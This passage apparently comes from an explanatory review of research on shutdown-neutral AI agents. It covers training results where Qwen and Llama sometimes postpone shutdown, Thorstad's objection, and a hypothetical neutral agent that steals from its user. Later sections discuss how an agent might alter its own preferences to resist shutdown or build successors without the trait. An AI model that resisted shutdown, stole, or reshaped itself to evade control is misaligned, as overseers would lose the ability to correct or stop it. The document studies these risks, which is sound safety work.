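Random answering can't explain these results, because it would have moved both models towards 50%. The training had covered only choices between runs of fixed lengths, but it also affected the models' choices about probabilities, as Thornley's argument predicts.

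The safety of the result depends on how the software selects the model's answers. If it always takes the most likely answer, the trained Qwen would almost never postpone its shutdown. If it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, Qwen would postpone its shutdown about three times in ten. Over ten independent opportunities, it would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once.

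The researchers also checked whether the models had simply learned to avoid anything that affected shutdown. Qwen behaved roughly as the theory requires. It favoured changing the shutdown time when that improved its work at each run length, was close to undecided when the change didn't affect its work, and weakly avoided the change when it made its work worse. Llama was reluctant to change the shutdown time even when doing so would have improved its work.

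In the main test, models could influence shutdown only by postponing it. Nobody has yet shown that the same training would stop a model from giving something up to be shut down sooner.

### What people lose when the agent ignores its chances

In the small gridworld, an agent that always presses the button collects coins worth 4, while one that presses it half the time averages 3, and both score 1 for Usefulness. Thorstad objects that this measure doesn't show the value people give up. If the coin in the longer run were worth 100, the agent with maximum Neutrality would still press the button only half the time and average 51. The loss has no upper limit, because the coin could be worth any amount.

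Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not paying their taxes. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can for each possible run length but ignores that it could run longer and might then do much more good. Thorstad regards this as a high safety tax and doubts that people should accept it before they have better evidence that AI systems will resist shutdown when it matters.

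Thornley had already answered part of this objection. Outside training, a neutral agent doesn't choose at random how long to run, and it can still work on long projects. It also doesn't make the tax-dodger's mistake, because it has no preference between a long run and a short one. The tax-dodger would rather pay the tax and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, so they should care which is more likely.

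This defends the agent's consistency, but people may still lose a great deal. In one of Thornley's own examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running the next day, it will earn another $100. Stealing raises the chance that people shut it down before then from 1% to 99%. On average, honest work is worth $100 to the user and stealing is worth $3. The neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing brings in a dollar more whichever day the run ends.

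An agent with no preference about how long it runs would often set off alarms and get itself shut down, but through carelessness rather than because it wanted the response. Thornley replies that people can then retrain it, since it doesn't resist. If they teach it to place no value on the stolen $2, it will choose the $1 it can get honestly. Developers could retrain it as many times as they needed, but they would first have to discover each kind of recklessness, perhaps after it had done harm.

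A neutral agent can still take care to avoid some dangers. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car damages a robot but doesn't shorten its run. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot will receive the signal after four days, and each day's work is worth 1. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of completing all four days' work or none, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it loses a day but completes the other three, for a total of 3, so it waits.

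How much people lose also depends on who decides when a run ends. A company that wants a project to continue can leave the agent on. People lose more when the agent would have to act to keep running, such as by spending an hour preparing a request for more time.

### Whether the trait lasts

Exact indifference is fragile because improving one option creates a preference for it. A preferential gap avoids this problem, but the agent could still lose the gap by changing its own preferences or through later training.

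One reason for such an agent to change its preferences is that a series of trades can exploit its lack of preference between long and short runs. It might swap a long run worth 4 for a short run worth 2, and then swap that for a long run worth 3. Each trade is acceptable to the agent, but it ends up with a worse long run than it started with. Thornley argues that the agent can avoid this without changing its preferences, by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. This is possible, but designers would have to train the agent to do it.

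The example of the coin and the robot gives another reason. Before the coin lands, the agent does better by its own rule if something will resist shutdown after tails. Instead of building a robot, it could change its own preferences so that it would resist shutdown itself. Thornley accepts this concern but expects such changes to be difficult, to use up resources, and to be easy for people to notice, because a neutral agent won't give anything up to hide them.

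The agent might also build other agents that lack the trait. A reply in the comments on *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST by itself gives no guarantee against this. Exact copies of the agent will be neutral too. To build a capable agent without the trait, the agent would probably have to run its own training process, which people could watch for. This is less reassuring if the agent can hire or call on an existing AI system that was never trained to be neutral.

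Thornley thinks POST should hold up better in unfamiliar situations than an attempt to teach human values, because it is a simple condition and developers can easily observe how long a run lasts. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing POST with other conditions. Their tests so far have used small gridworlds and multiple-choice questions, in which the model could see exactly how each option would affect its shutdown. An agent doing real work would have to recognize for itself that an action would affect its shutdown.

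*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) models shutdown as a state that an agent can't leave, and considers agents that eventually enter that state even though they could have avoided it. These include both agents that work for a long time first and agents, like those of Martin and colleagues, that shut down as soon as they can.

A guarantee that an agent will eventually shut down can be fragile. An agent with a 1% chance of shutting down at each step is certain to stop eventually, after 100 steps on average. If a new setting lowers that chance by one percentage point, to zero, the agent never stops. Developers would therefore also want a limit on how long shutdown could take. Meeting that limit wouldn't show that an agent was neutral, because an agent can shut down on time and still be willing to give something up to change when it shuts down.

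Later training may be the most serious threat to an agent's neutrality. In Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds, agents trained only on the value of the coins had a Neutrality of zero. If developers trained a neutral agent further with an ordinary reward, in tasks where it could affect how long it ran, they would probably teach it to prefer whichever length earned the most reward. The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests that companies use DReST in the environments they already train in, and give agents visible ways to stop early or ask for more time. But if a company releases a model's parameters, anyone can train it further without DReST. Cullen and colleagues don't report how quickly such training would reduce neutrality. They could find out by continuing to train their DReST agents on the ordinary reward and measuring Neutrality during the training.
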